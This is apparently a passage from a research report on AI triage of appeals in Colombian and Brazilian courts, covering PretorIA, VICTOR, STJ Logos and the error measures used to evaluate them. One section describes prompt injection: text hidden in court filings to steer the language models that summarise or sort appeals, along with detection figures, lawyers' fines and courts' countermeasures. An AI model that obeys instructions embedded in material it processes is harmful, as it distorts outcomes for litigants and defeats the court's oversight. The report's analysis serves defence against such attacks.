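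Prometea and PretorIA are easy to confuse, and the developers' publicity made this worse. The developers reported that in the trial, Prometea read 2,016 rulings and suggested 32 priority cases in under two minutes, which they estimated would take a person 96 working days. Saavedra and Upegui found the same claim attached to PretorIA on the developers' website, although PretorIA does not suggest cases. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice credits Prometea with a reduction from 96 days to two minutes, a figure that probably also comes from this trial. The comparison assumes that a person gets through 21 rulings a day, which is plausible, but it does not measure whether the 32 cases were the right ones.

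The confusion persists in later sources. In September 2025, the Oxford institute listed PretorIA and Prometea as separate tools that the court uses, and credited Prometea with flagging urgent tutelas. Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales no sustituirlas* (2026) quotes Erick Rincón, dean of law at the university that managed the project, as saying that PretorIA selects cases by the judge's criteria without replacing the judge's decision. His description is hard to reconcile with the 2021 review, but he may have been speaking loosely, or the court may have added a function since then.

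The Oxford description of PretorIA as a "trained search engine" is still the best recent one. The word "trained" may mean that the court no longer relies on handwritten rules, but the institute gives no technical details. It also quotes an unnamed Colombian judge on plans for a system that would let judges ask questions about a case file in ordinary language.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

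Saavedra and Upegui finished their research in December 2020, before PretorIA went into use. They had agreements and contracts, the court's answers to their information requests, and an interview with its secretary general and technical team. They did not have the source code. The court told them the program was open source but the developers had not yet delivered the code. The manuals were not available either, because the system was still changing.

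Their review therefore contains no accuracy figure. The technical team told them that it had labelled about 2,500 rulings by hand and would compare those labels with the program's. It said it would need to repeat the comparison with new rulings for as long as the court used this method. At the time, the team was still deciding which categories worked well enough to keep. The later accounts from Oxford and Rosario contain no results from these comparisons.

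The reviewers also suggested ways to measure efficiency, such as whether students write summaries faster with the system and whether the chamber processes more files a month. Both measures are sensible, but they cover only speed, the one aim missing from the court's own criteria, so PretorIA could do well on both without helping the court choose better cases.

Saavedra and Upegui found no tangible risk to individual rights, mainly because nobody has a right to have a tutela selected and people still make the choice. The first reason is sound under Colombian law. The second is weaker, because a person searching by label sees the files that have the label, and a file without it may get no attention unless someone requests it. Saavedra and Upegui also recommend watching how staff use the system in practice, partly because some of the court's rulings extend to everyone in the same situation as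 the claimant.

### How many tutelas arrive

Published figures for the court's workload range from about 1,700 to 5,600 tutelas a day, mostly because they cover different years and count days differently.

The 620,242 files of 2019 come to about 12,000 a week, the figure in the 2021 review. That is 1,700 a day over the calendar year, or about 2,500 a day over roughly 250 working days. The second figure is close to the 2,400 a day that Paola Meneses, the court's president, gave for 2019 in an interview cited in a Universidad del Rosario article. The same article gives 57,800 files a year, or 160 per calendar day, for the court's early years. Comparing 160 with 2,400 therefore overstates the growth as fifteenfold, when the yearly totals grew less than elevenfold.

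Intake has since risen a lot. Meneses put it at 5,000 a day in February 2026. By August it was 5,600, according to Semana's *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte* (2026), and she expected the court to need until 2028 to catch up. If the daily figures cover only working days, 5,600 a day is about 1.4 million a year. PretorIA's 4,500 cases a day in 2025 fit this trend and may be that year's normal intake, in which case the Oxford institute's yearly total is out of date.

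### Explicit ranking or discretion

The Swiss labels and PretorIA leave open whether a court should rank its cases by a stated rule at all. One argument for doing so is consistency. The Colombian selection chamber changes every month and the students change too, so the court may select a ruling in March and pass over an almost identical one in April. A fixed rule would treat the two alike, but it would also repeat its mistakes. If it misses a claim because judges in one region use an unusual term, it will miss every such claim, whereas some of the students would probably notice.

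Open criteria also make favouritism harder. The court's separate system for assigning files to justices is an example. Semana's *Corte Constitucional niega irregularidades en el sistema de reparto de expedientes* (2026) reports that when suspicions of interference with the system arose in August 2026, the court replied that the software applies predefined rules uniformly and that no operator can choose who gets a file. The article adds that stored records allow an audit. An audit would be more convincing than the court's own defence, but a court that selects cases at its discretion could not offer even that defence, because it has no rule against which anyone could check its choices.

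One objection to publishing the criteria is that lawyers will write to suit them. This is a serious problem for software that reads appeals, but less so for PretorIA, which reads judges' rulings, because a lawyer would first have to get the judge to use the right words.

Defenders of discretion can point out that the most valuable case may not fit any existing category. Novelty is among the court's own criteria, and staff can only write rules for problems they have already thought of. The Swiss results also give little hope that a program can recognise future influence from the facts. But discretion requires somebody to look at the files. With 5,600 files a day and nine people in the preselection unit, each person would have to consider more than 600 a day, so even with the students' help, much of the discretion must be nominal. Using labels to deal with familiar health claims quickly could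 leave staff more time for the strange ones.

Another argument for discretion, which is harder to answer, is that a ranking normally scores each case on its own, but the value of selecting a case depends on what else the court selects. If the 200 highest-scoring tutelas all concern the same insurer's refusal to pay for the same drug, the court needs only one or two of them to settle the law. The next place should go to a case about something else, even if its score is much lower. Software can allow for this by grouping similar cases first and choosing from each group, but someone must decide which differences are large enough to make a new group.

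Ranking by importance also conflicts with ranking by urgency here. Two of those 200 patients' appeals are enough to set a precedent, but the other 198 patients need their drug just as urgently.

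## Language models that sort by written instructions

In 2020, staff at Colombia's Constitutional Court had to write and test new keyword rules to change what PretorIA detected. Engineers need appeals with new labels to change what VICTOR detects. With a language model, a clerk can change the task by editing a sentence in the prompt, the model's written instructions.

### Where the specification lies

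A classifier's specification comes mostly from its training labels. For a language model it is spread over four things, and people can change each of them without new training data:

- The prompt, including any standing instructions from the developers that the clerk may never see.
- The model version. The same prompt can produce different answers after engineers or a supplier replace the model.
- The retrieved documents. A file may be too long to give the model whole, and the model may need precedents that are not in the file. A search program then picks out extracts and adds them to the prompt. If the search misses a page, the model answers without it.
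- The format of the answer. A model that must answer yes or no will usually pick one even when the file is ambiguous. If the format also allows "unclear", the court can send those files to a clerk.

This would help the retired nurse in the Theme 810 example. VICTOR's labels had no category for her question, but a court can use a prompt to ask a language model whether her appeal raises the question in Theme 810 or a different one. That is the legal test itself rather than a proxy for it. A lawyer can also read the prompt and object to it, which is hardly possible with the numbers inside a classifier.

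Even a readable prompt doesn't fully describe what the system does. How a model responds to a word like "relevant" depends on training that the court probably didn't carry out. A model may sort some files differently under two prompts that a lawyer would consider equivalent, and the only way to find out how many is to run both prompts on the same files.

A classifier needs labelled appeals before it can sort anything. VICTOR's labels took years of staff work, but they also gave the engineers a set of appeals to test the program on. A court that starts from a prompt gets answers without any labelled appeals, so it may have nothing to check the answers against. To measure recall and precision, somebody still has to read a few hundred appeals and record the right answer for each, but the court can start using the program without doing this work and may never do it.

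### STJ Logos

The STJ's main system of this kind is Logos, which the court developed in-house. Staff use it to draft decisions, and can also ask questions about a case file in a chat, search the court's pending cases and case law in ordinary language, and correct grammar. According to the STJ's *Relatório do Presidente*, each judge's office can also write its own prompts in a "Central de Comandos" (command centre) and share them with other offices.

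The court presents Logos as an aid to analysis and drafting rather than a triage system, but users can also sort appeals with several of its functions. They can ask the chat about admissibility, search for similar cases, or use a custom prompt to label appeals however their office wants. The court describes the command centre but doesn't reproduce any of the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them sort appeals or what legal tests they contain. The court also doesn't name the underlying language model.

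The admissibility tool that the court finished in June 2026 is a separate project. Its name, *Admissibilidade Cotejada*, means roughly "admissibility by comparison", which suggests that it compares an appeal with the decision being appealed. The STJ appointed the people responsible for the project in January 2025, in an order that cites an internal file from 2022, so the idea may be older than Logos. The court has not said whether the tool uses a classifier, a language model or both.

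All 33 judges' offices have had practical training in Logos, which emphasized building and refining prompts for drafts. By mid-2026, more than 1,100 employees had taken at least one course. *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* (Bonin, 2026) reported in November on plans for the justices to have their own training.

A committee of three justices oversees technology and AI at the court. Its August minutes, STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026), record 32 training classes for judges' offices in May and June. The committee suggested formalizing the sharing of good practices between offices and asked for proposals to automate more of the court's administrative work with Logos. Neither the minutes nor the presidency's report mentions a test that a prompt must pass before other offices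 copy it, although sharing would spread a badly written prompt as quickly as a well-written one.

The main safeguard is therefore the person who reads the output, and Brazil's judicial AI rules require human supervision. Cardoso (2026), a federal judge writing in the STJ's own journal, doubts in *O dever de fundamentação e o uso de inteligência artificial* that this is enough. He points out that a judge can formally review a generated text without working through the reasoning behind it. The text may cite the right statutes and precedents and still fail to address the argument that made the case different.

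Cardoso argues that this can happen but does not measure how often it does. He also acknowledges that the danger is older than AI, since courts were reusing standard texts long before. His objection is especially strong for admissibility, because a fluent draft explaining that an appeal fails looks much the same whether or not the appeal does fail, and the reviewer has to open the file to find out.

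### What the published figures measure

The performance figures for Logos measure use and speed. Between February 2025 and June 2026, staff drafted 261,117 decisions with the help of its main functions. That is a little under a quarter of all the court's decisions in those 17 months, assuming the court kept up its 2025 pace.

The STJ also reports that offices that used Logos for at least a quarter of their drafts issued about 25% more decisions in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024, before the program was introduced. This is weak evidence for the program, because the court brought in up to 350 temporary judges over roughly the same period and hired 214 new employees, most of whom went to judges' offices. Offices that chose to use Logos heavily may also differ from the rest. The court gives no figure for offices that used it little, which would be the obvious comparison.

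Even if the 25% figure were sound, it would measure only output. The STJ has published no accuracy or error figures for Logos alongside it, so nobody outside the court can tell how often Logos gave a wrong answer about an appeal or how often staff corrected one.

### One legal test in two wordings

Each office can write its own prompts, so two offices can word the same legal test differently. For example, the instruction "flag appeals that require re-examination of evidence" comes from Súmula 7, a rule the STJ adopted in 1990, which bars special appeals that merely seek to have evidence re-examined. A flag under this instruction marks the appeal for refusal.

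The rule depends on an accepted distinction between finding facts and classifying them in law. The STJ may decide how the law classifies the facts that the lower court has settled, but it may not reweigh the evidence to reach different facts. For example, if the lower court found that a driver passed a school at 90 km/h, the STJ must accept that speed but may decide whether driving at it was negligent.

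Suppose one office writes Version A and another writes Version B:

- Version A: "Flag the appeal if the court would have to consider the facts and evidence of the case to decide it."
- Version B: "Flag the appeal if it asks the court to change a finding of fact."

A busy clerk could reasonably write either paraphrase. Suppose a bank customer appeals. The state court found that the bank kept her on a credit blacklist for fourteen months after she had paid her debt and ignored two letters from her. It called this an ordinary annoyance and awarded her nothing. She accepts all the findings of fact and argues only that they amount to harm the law compensates.

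The model flags her appeal under Version A, because nobody can decide it without considering the fourteen months and the letters. It does not flag the appeal under Version B, because she asks for no change in the facts. Version B is right, because her appeal concerns how the law classifies settled facts, and Súmula 7 does not bar it.

Version B isn't necessarily right for every office. Suppose a builder also appeals, after the state court found no proof that his client had approved some extra work. He writes that he raises a purely legal question, whether the law entitles a builder to payment for approved extras. He never asks the court to change a finding, but his argument fails unless the client did approve the work.

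| Appeal | Version A | Version B | Correct result under Súmula 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| Builder | Flag | No flag | Flag |

Version A's error screens out the customer's appeal, while Version B's error makes a judge spend some time on the builder's. If 2% of the 53,751 special appeals filed in 2025 resembled the customer's, Version A would wrongly mark about 1,075 for refusal. A court that measured only how many files it cleared would prefer Version A.

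A capable model might avoid both errors, because Súmula 7 very likely appears many times in its training text and the model could use the rule to interpret either wording. But the court would then be relying on the model to correct for flaws in the instruction, and the next version might follow the words more literally.

A better instruction would put the steps of the legal test in order: "List the findings of fact in the judgment under appeal. Flag the appeal only if it cannot succeed unless one of those findings is wrong." This gets both cases right, and a clerk can check the list against the judgment. It still depends on the search program supplying the correct judgment, and it needs an "unclear" option for cases where the lower court never dealt with a fact that matters.

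The instruction should tell the model to examine how the argument works, because appellants know about Súmula 7 and often declare that their appeals comply with it. A model that accepted such declarations would pass almost any appeal that included one. The television presenter Xuxa Meneghel, for example, told the STJ that applying the statutes she relied on did not depend on any analysis of facts or evidence. The court's Presidency had refused her appeal because it did not answer the lower court's grounds for blocking it, and a panel declined to consider her challenge because she gave no valid reason for contesting that refusal.

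An office could compare two wordings with little effort by running both on the same few hundred appeals and reading only the files that are sorted differently. This would expose cases like the customer's but miss any appeal that both versions get wrong.

### Hidden commands in filings

A language model receives the court's prompt and the text of the appeal together, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will treat only the prompt as instructions. Someone can exploit this with a hidden command, or prompt injection, which is text placed in a filing for the AI system to obey and human readers to miss. Massicano (2026), in *O comando escondido no PDF e a lição que o Supremo deixou*, compares it to handing a judge a letter with an invisible note on the back, addressed to the assistant who will summarise it.

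A classifier like VICTOR has no written instructions to override. A lawyer could still try to fill an appeal with words typical of a favourable theme, but the words would have to be visible, and someone might find them odd.

Bonin's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (2026) reports that the STJ had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by 11 November 2026. Ten days earlier, the television programme Fantástico had reported a total of 83 cases across the state courts, the STJ and the STF, a count repeated in RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because the first counts filings and the second counts cases.

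The court detected forty commands, a tiny number for a court that receives half a million cases a year. It may have missed others, and the forty can't be converted into a rate without the number of filings it checked.

The STF's first case became public in September 2026. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that the court's technology department alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin's office to hidden text in an appeal about a public-sector job. The text appeared twice, was more than 400 words long each time, and combined arguments for the appeal with a suggested outcome. The lawyer admitted it, took personal responsibility, and said his client had not known. He said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had never examined his question.

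Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him two minimum wages, or 3,242 reais. Zanin also had the bar association and federal prosecutors notified, and said that he does not use AI to analyse cases. The two justices voted on the opening day of an online judgment, so their votes do not establish the final outcome.

Within a week Moraes had fined another lawyer 5,000 reais. According to Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, that lawyer was defending a man accused over the 8 January 2023 attacks on Brazil's government buildings. The lawyer denies knowing that the command was in the document, and had appealed by early November.

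Lower courts had dealt with the problem months before. In June, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) described cases in São Paulo, Pará and Paraíba. A labour court in Pará imposed a fine of about 84,250 reais, 10% of the value of the claim, according to the Mato Grosso bar association (OAB-MT). That is 26 times the fine proposed in the STF's first case. In Rondônia, the state bar suspended a lawyer as a precaution before the court's formal notice arrived, according to *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026).

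Neither Macia nor RedeTV! reports that a hidden command changed a ruling. In sorting, however, a command could succeed just by changing who reads the appeal. If an appellant's command got the appeal a full review, a judge would open the file and might notice the text. But the other party could hide a command in its own papers to get the appeal refused, and nobody would then have much reason to check the file.

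### How the courts have responded

Some of the response is technical. The STF's technology department found the text in Zanin's case, and by August 2026 the STJ was using its new AI hardware to check filings for hidden commands. Paraíba's state court has also strengthened its AI system against them, according to PB Agora's *Prompt Injection*. Luis Felipe Salomão, who became president of the STJ in August, points out that every everyday system has barriers against this sort of fraud. The comparison is fair, but there is no way to tell from the 40 filings caught how many others went undetected.

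After the first cases, the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of most Brazilian courts, issued recommendations on prevention. *Nota Técnica 2635739* (2026), by the CNJ's technical staff, covers attachments, outside documents and the reference material that AI systems search, as well as petitions. This wider scope makes sense because a model can pick up an instruction from any material it is given. The note also proposes a national programme for judicial AI security.

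Court employees may also paste filings into commercial chatbots, where the court's own scanning offers no protection. In May the STJ's technology committee discussed a hidden-command case from the news and stressed the need for rules on outside AI tools. According to its minutes for that month, titled *Reunião da Comissão* like those for August, an internal group was already drafting such rules.

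Minas Gerais's state court emphasized the judge more. Its research unit, CIJMG (2026), distinguishes hidden commands from careless use of AI, such as citing a precedent that a chatbot invented. It treats careless use as negligence and hidden commands as inherently deliberate, a form of procedural fraud. Acre's unit, CIJAC, considered adopting the same analysis in its *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026), which describes hidden commands as a new type of bad-faith litigation.

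The distinction is sound for most cases, but it is harder to apply to the second STF fine. Lawyers reuse documents and sign papers that colleagues prepared. If the lawyer is telling the truth, the person who acted deliberately was not the person who paid the fine. Clients are in a similar position, since the one in Zanin's case apparently knew nothing about the text filed in her name.

CIJMG also regards the judge's own conduct in using AI as the most effective barrier. This is persuasive for a judge who reads the file and uses a summary as a check, but much less so at the sorting stage, where courts use software because nobody has time to read every file. A clerk who sees only the summary has no independent way to notice that something distorted it.

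### Writing openly for a machine reader

Lawyers have good reasons to write for software without hiding anything. The bank customer's lawyer could begin the appeal with a one-page summary that states the legal question, cites the pages where the state court set out the facts, and says that the client accepts those facts. This would help a model apply Súmula 7 correctly and would help a clerk just as much.

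Unlike a hidden command, such a summary is visible to the judge and the other party, who can check and answer it. It also informs the reader without interfering with the court's instructions. Moraes's decision made a similar distinction, holding that the command went beyond the regular use of AI tools, as reported in Terra's *Moraes multa advogado de réu do 8/01* (2026). The lawyer in the STF's first case could have printed most of his 400 words openly as argument.

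Some visible text is harder to judge than hidden commands. A party that openly tells any AI system to favour its appeal deceives nobody, but it is still trying to replace the court's instructions with its own. A visible summary can also mislead without containing a command, for example by presenting a disputed fact as settled. Scanning for hidden text will not catch this. The other party can correct the summary in its reply, but that helps only if the system or a clerk also reads the reply.

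## Measured errors and what an accuracy figure leaves out

Researchers have measured how often programs mislabel Brazilian court papers, but they used research datasets and prototypes, not a sorting system in daily use at the STF or the STJ. Their results still suggest where errors tend to occur and how easily people can overlook them when the score is high.

### How a useless system scores 95%

Suppose 10,000 appeals arrive and 500 of them deserve full review. System A sends none to full review. It is 95% accurate because it is right about the other 9,500, but it misses all 500 deserving appeals. System B catches 90% of the deserving appeals and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It finds 450, misses 50 and wastes judges' time on 475 others. Its accuracy is 94.75%, slightly lower than System A's.

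B scores well above A on average F1, the measure the Swiss study used. But F1 still gives equal weight to a missed appeal and a wasted reading. System C, which flags less readily, finds only 300 of the deserving appeals and wrongly flags 100 others.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserving appeals found | 0 | 450 | 300 |
| Deserving appeals missed | 500 | 50 | 200 |
| Appeals wrongly flagged | 0 | 475 | 100 |
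| Accuracy | 95% | 94.75% | 97% |
| Precision | none flagged | 49% | 75% |
| Average F1 | 49% | 80% | 83% |

C scores higher than B on accuracy, precision and average F1, yet it screens out four times as many deserving appeals. To choose between them, the court has to decide how much worse one error is than the other. Switching from C to B keeps 150 more deserving appeals but adds 375 wasted readings, or 2.5 for each additional appeal kept. If a judge needs half an hour to discard a file, that is 75 minutes per appeal. Many people would think this worthwhile, but a court without the time may still choose C.

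The two errors also differ in who notices them. A judge who opens a wrongly flagged file can see that it doesn't deserve the time, and may well complain. Wrongly screening out an appeal harms the litigant, but nobody at the court has a reason to open the file again. If the litigant protests, it is one of thousands of protests from people whose appeals were mostly hopeless. A court that adjusts its software in response to staff complaints will therefore tend to move from B towards C.

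All this assumes that a flag sends the appeal to a judge. But when a program matches an appeal to a theme that the STF has already decided, the match can end the appeal. A wrong match is then the harmful error, so high precision protects litigants. Higher recall only saves the court time, because a person sorts any appeal the program fails to match.

### Telling one court paper from another

One program tested in an undergraduate thesis at the Federal University of São Carlos (UFSCar) behaves almost exactly like System A. The thesis, Bertho (2025), *Arquiteturas híbridas explicáveis com modelos lineares e LLMs para classificação de peças*, compared programs that sort the papers in the VICTOR dataset into six types: extraordinary appeals, challenges to a refusal to send an appeal up, judgments under appeal, original rulings, lower-court orders on admissibility, and everything else. Bertho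 used the smallest public version of the data and kept its existing split of 38,817 training documents, 25,455 validation documents and 25,303 test documents. About 96% of the test documents belong to the "everything else" category.

The first row below is a calculation from those counts, and the others are Bertho's test results, all in percent.

| | Accuracy | Average F1 | F1 on extraordinary appeals | F1 on challenges to a refusal |
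|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "everything else" | 95.6 | 16.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes | 96.1 | 34.5 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 98.0 | 82.2 | 74.6 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 98.3 | 82.6 | 77.7 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 98.4 | 82.4 | 82.2 | 60.7 |

Naive Bayes, which compares how often each word occurs in each type of document, was 96.1% accurate but recognised none of the 203 challenges in the test. Such challenges made up about half of the STF's new cases in the first half of 2025. The support vector machine, which also works from word counts, was less than two percentage points more accurate, but its average F1 was more than twice as high. Part of the F1 gap arose because Bertho weighted errors on rare types more heavily when training the support vector machine but not when training Naive Bayes.

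Gemma 3 is a family of language models from Google, and the two versions tested are very small by current standards. After Bertho trained them further on the same documents, they raised the average F1 by less than half a point. With only 146 to 301 test documents in each of the rarer types, a difference that small could easily be chance. The smaller Gemma model also read at most the first 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each document, while the support vector machine used the whole text. Bertho's explanation is that each type of paper has its stock phrases, so word counts already capture most of what matters. This is convincing for document types, but it gives no reason to expect word counts to do as well on a question like whether an appellant accepts the lower court's findings of fact.

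Luz de Araujo and colleagues had tried the same task in 2020, but they scored each page separately, so their figures are not comparable with Bertho's. Their best program also used the order of the pages. On the larger of their two labelled versions, it still misclassified 45% of the first pages of challenges and 42% of the first pages of extraordinary appeals as inside pages of miscellaneous papers. If a later program reads only the main documents, an error like this can make it miss the start of the appeal.

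The court's real files are probably harder to classify than the ones tested. About a tenth of the files reached the STF as volumes of several documents with no index, and the team had document labels only for files that held a single document. The labelled version has 2.1 million of the dataset's 4.6 million pages, so the test of document types left out more than half the pages, including the volumes that a clerk would most want help with.

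### Matching appeals to themes

For theme classification, Luz de Araujo and colleagues randomly split the appeals into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, keeping each theme's share the same in all three parts. Their best program, XGBoost, combines 500 small decision trees for each theme. On the full dataset, it reached an average F1 of 88.4% across the 28 named themes and a class for all other themes. Because these results date from 2020 and the program ignores word order, they are a historical baseline, not an estimate of what current models can do.

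Accuracy varied widely around the average. It was 99.5% for Theme 951, the narrow question about a 47.11% salary adjustment, but 74.5% for Theme 339, on the duty to give reasons for judgments, which was the third-lowest result. This fits the idea that narrow themes are easier to match, although accuracy reached 89% for the equally broad Theme 660, on the right to be heard. Theme 810, the closest entry to the retired nurse's appeal, had an accuracy of 95.3%, but all these scores measure agreement with the staff's tags.

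The paper gives only F1 for each theme, not precision and recall separately, although wrong matches and missed matches have very different consequences. An F1 of about 74.5% for Theme 339 could come from 60% precision and 98% recall, which would mean four in ten matches are wrong. It could also come from 98% precision and 60% recall. Only one match in fifty would then be wrong, and the other errors would be files left for a clerk.

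Dividing the appeals randomly into training and test sets probably raises the scores too. Lawyers in mass litigation reuse the same petition for hundreds of clients, so a test appeal may be nearly a copy of one in the training data. Stern and colleagues avoided some of this in the Swiss study by testing on cases from later years.

*LegalAnalytics* (Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, 2025) is a newer system for the same task. It suggests the most relevant themes for an appeal and highlights the passages behind each suggestion, so that a user can compare them with the precedent. It finds those passages with LIME, a method that deletes words at random and records how much the program's output changes. Dozens of legal experts tried the system, and their feedback was consistently positive. That is good evidence that people find it helpful, but an expert can like a tool and still miss its errors.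 The highlighted passages should at least make a wrong match easier to spot, because the user can see whether they concern the question in the theme.

A written explanation can make a wrong label look plausible. Bertho gave a Gemma model a document, the label the classifier had chosen and the ten words or phrases that had counted most in that choice, and asked it to explain why the document was compatible with the label. In a sample of 30 documents, the explanations mentioned 79% of those words and phrases. That figure measures how well the explanations reflect what the classifier relied on, not whether the labels are right. Since the prompt asks the model to justify whatever label it is given, the model will probably write a plausible justification for a wrong label too.

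### From a labelled test to a larger collection

*Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of a high score that did not carry over. A binding precedent is a short rule that the STF publishes and that lower courts and public bodies must follow. For legal research, the team wanted to find past STF decisions on the subjects of five such rules, including decisions that never cite them. The team was not sorting incoming appeals.

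The researchers started with 29,743 decisions that cite at least one of the ten most-cited binding precedents. They deleted the citations and trained programs to tell which decisions had cited each of the five rules, holding back a random 10% for testing. The best program for each rule had an F1 between 97% and 99%. When the researchers then ran the programs on 634,068 decisions from the relevant branches of law, most of them unlabeled, the programs flagged far too many.

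Much of this depends on how common the relevant decisions are. One of the five rules restricts the use of handcuffs. In the test, an LSTM (an older kind of neural network that reads text in order) had 92.8% recall and 89.5% precision for this rule. It made about 77 correct flags and 9 wrong ones among nearly 3,000 decisions, so it wrongly flagged 0.3% of the decisions that were not about handcuffs. At that rate, it would make almost 2,000 wrong flags across 634,068 decisions, against about 770 correct ones. Precision would fall to 28% even if the program were just as good at its task.

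The real result was much worse. Even after the researchers raised the score that a decision needed for a flag from 0.5 to 0.998, the LSTM flagged about 15,900 decisions, and only 4.4% of them contained a word for handcuffs. The program relied on the word "use", from the phrase "use of handcuffs", and flagged thousands of decisions about the use of other things. "Use" had been a good clue in the training data, which covered only ten rules. After the same kind of adjustment, 88% of the decisions that a support vector machine flagged mentioned handcuffs.

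Other programs failed in ways that would matter for sorting appeals:

- Four of the five models flagged a cluster of decisions from April 2017 as being about defence lawyers' access to evidence. Justice Edson Fachin had authorised 255 corruption investigations in very similar language, and a standard passage about the rights of the defence probably misled the programs. The decisions themselves were mainly about something else.
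- A program called a random forest had perfect precision in the test for a rule on prisoners' transfer to less strict regimes, but only 75% recall. In the larger collection it failed to pick up a surge of relevant decisions from 2006 to 2008. A keyword search found 659 of them. The program had come to depend on two incidental words that many of those decisions did not contain.

Tinarrage and colleagues found these failures by reading samples and comparing the programs with one another and with simple keyword searches. The labelled test alone would not have revealed most of them.

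Castro Junior, Silva and Manso (2026) also moved from one collection to another in *Modelo em duas etapas para classificar petições iniciais previdenciárias*. The article, published in the journal of Goiás's state court, describes a proof of concept for social-security claims. The documents are initial petitions, which open a case, not appeals. The ten themes come from a federal programme to reduce social-security litigation and have their own numbering.

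The system works in two steps. A filter decides whether a petition belongs to any of the ten themes, and a second classifier chooses the theme. The second classifier's data consisted of 400 petitions from the federal court for southern Brazil, 40 for each theme. The researchers then ran the system on 11,574 petitions from the federal court for Rio de Janeiro and Espírito Santo. The filter passed 597 and rejected 10,977.

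Legal experts checked samples of the petitions that got through:

| Theme | Petitions checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | All correct or partly correct |
| 2 | 21 | 11 correct or partly correct |
| 4 | 11 | 10 correct or partly correct |
| 6 | 30 | 25 correct or partly correct |
| 7 | 10 | 20% correct |
| 8 | 12 | 50% correct |
| 9 | 13 | All only partly correct |
| 10 | 3 | All correct |

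The system put no petitions in Themes 3 and 5. Castro Junior and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the collection had any, and they report no check of the 10,977 rejected petitions. The article therefore gives some idea of precision but none of recall. If just 2% of the rejected petitions belonged to one of the themes, the filter would have missed about 220, and its recall would be at most 73%, even if all 597 petitions it passed were relevant.

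The filter may have rejected relevant petitions because of how it was trained. Its 200 examples of relevant petitions all came from the southern court, and its 200 examples of irrelevant ones came from the Rio court. It could have done well in training just by telling the two courts apart, for instance by their addresses or standard headings. Such a filter would reject most petitions from Rio whatever they were about. Most of the petitions probably did concern other subjects, so the high rejection rate doesn't prove that this happened, but the article contains no test that would rule it out.

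### Rare themes, poor scans and litigants without lawyers

Errors on rare themes are hard to measure because there are so few cases to test on. In one of their experiments, Luz de Araujo and colleagues had 1,486 test appeals but only one under Theme 350, two under Theme 895 and three under Theme 33. Theme 350 scored 100% and Theme 33 scored zero. Theme 895 went from zero to 100% when the program was also given the less important papers. The team warns that such scores are not very reliable. The result for Theme 10 in the social-security study, three correct petitions out of three, is also not very reliable, because a system that is wrong 40% of the time would still get all three right in about one sample in five.

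The hundreds of themes outside the dataset's 28 have no separate scores, and litigants whose appeals raise those themes are the most likely to need a careful reader.

Poor scans are a known problem, but their error rate has not been measured, and the VICTOR team did not publish separate scores for clean and damaged pages. A bad scan garbles the words that a word-counting program relies on. In both studies of document types, the programs' most common mistake was to put an important paper in the catch-all class, so an unreadable appeal could well end up there. A court could reduce the harm by sending pages with garbled text straight to a clerk.

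Litigants without lawyers may have a similar problem because they are less likely to use the standard phrases that a program has learned to associate with a theme. Lawyers write most appeals to Brazil's high courts, but anyone can file a habeas corpus petition, and Colombians need no lawyer for a tutela. PretorIA reads the lower judge's ruling rather than the claimant's own words, which should help people who write badly if the judge understood them. Some of the social-security petitions may also come from people without lawyers, since Brazil allows this for small federal claims.

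Luz de Araujo, Bertho, Tinarrage, Castro Junior and their co-authors break down their results by document type, theme or precedent. They do not report errors by whether the litigant had a lawyer, or by income, region, race or disability, so readers cannot tell from their work whether the programs fail some groups more often than others. Jacob Junior and Lobato, reviewing AI in the Brazilian judiciary, found a more general lack of detailed documentation, which makes it hard to evaluate the technology at all. The CNJ had counted 140 AI projects in 62 courts by 2023.

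### Is it enough to match a human?

Clerks also make sorting mistakes, so it would be unfair to reject a program for making any. Lage-Freitas and colleagues (2022) regard accuracy comparable to that of legal experts as satisfactory in *Predicting Brazilian Court Decisions*, which is about predicting outcomes, not sorting. There is a good argument for applying this standard to triage. If clerks miss 80 deserving appeals and a program misses 50, keeping the clerks for the sake of human judgement denies 30 more people a review.

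The human figure is missing. To get it, a court would have two people sort the same appeals without seeing each other's answers. Neither the VICTOR paper nor the social-security study reports such a comparison. The social-security experts needed a "partly correct" category, which suggests that the right label was not always obvious, but the article does not report how often they disagreed with one another.

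Court statistics are a poor substitute for measuring how often judges agree independently. The STJ's panels upheld 98.47% of screening refusals, but a panel sees the first decision before making its own and may be reluctant to overturn a colleague. Most appeals are also weak, so two careless readers who refused nearly everything would agree nearly all the time.

The earlier example shows how misleading raw agreement is. Suppose two clerks each perform like System B, catching 90% of the deserving appeals and wrongly flagging 5% of the others, and make their mistakes independently. They would agree on about 90% of the 10,000 appeals, but two people who each flagged 925 appeals at random would agree on 83%. Of the 925 appeals that one clerk flags, the other would flag only about 429.

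Even a reliable figure for human accuracy would depend on working conditions. A clerk with half an hour per case, the VICTOR team's estimate for the STF, is a much more demanding benchmark than one with two minutes at the end of the day. A court that compares its program with a hurried clerk should also ask whether the time saved would allow more careful reading.

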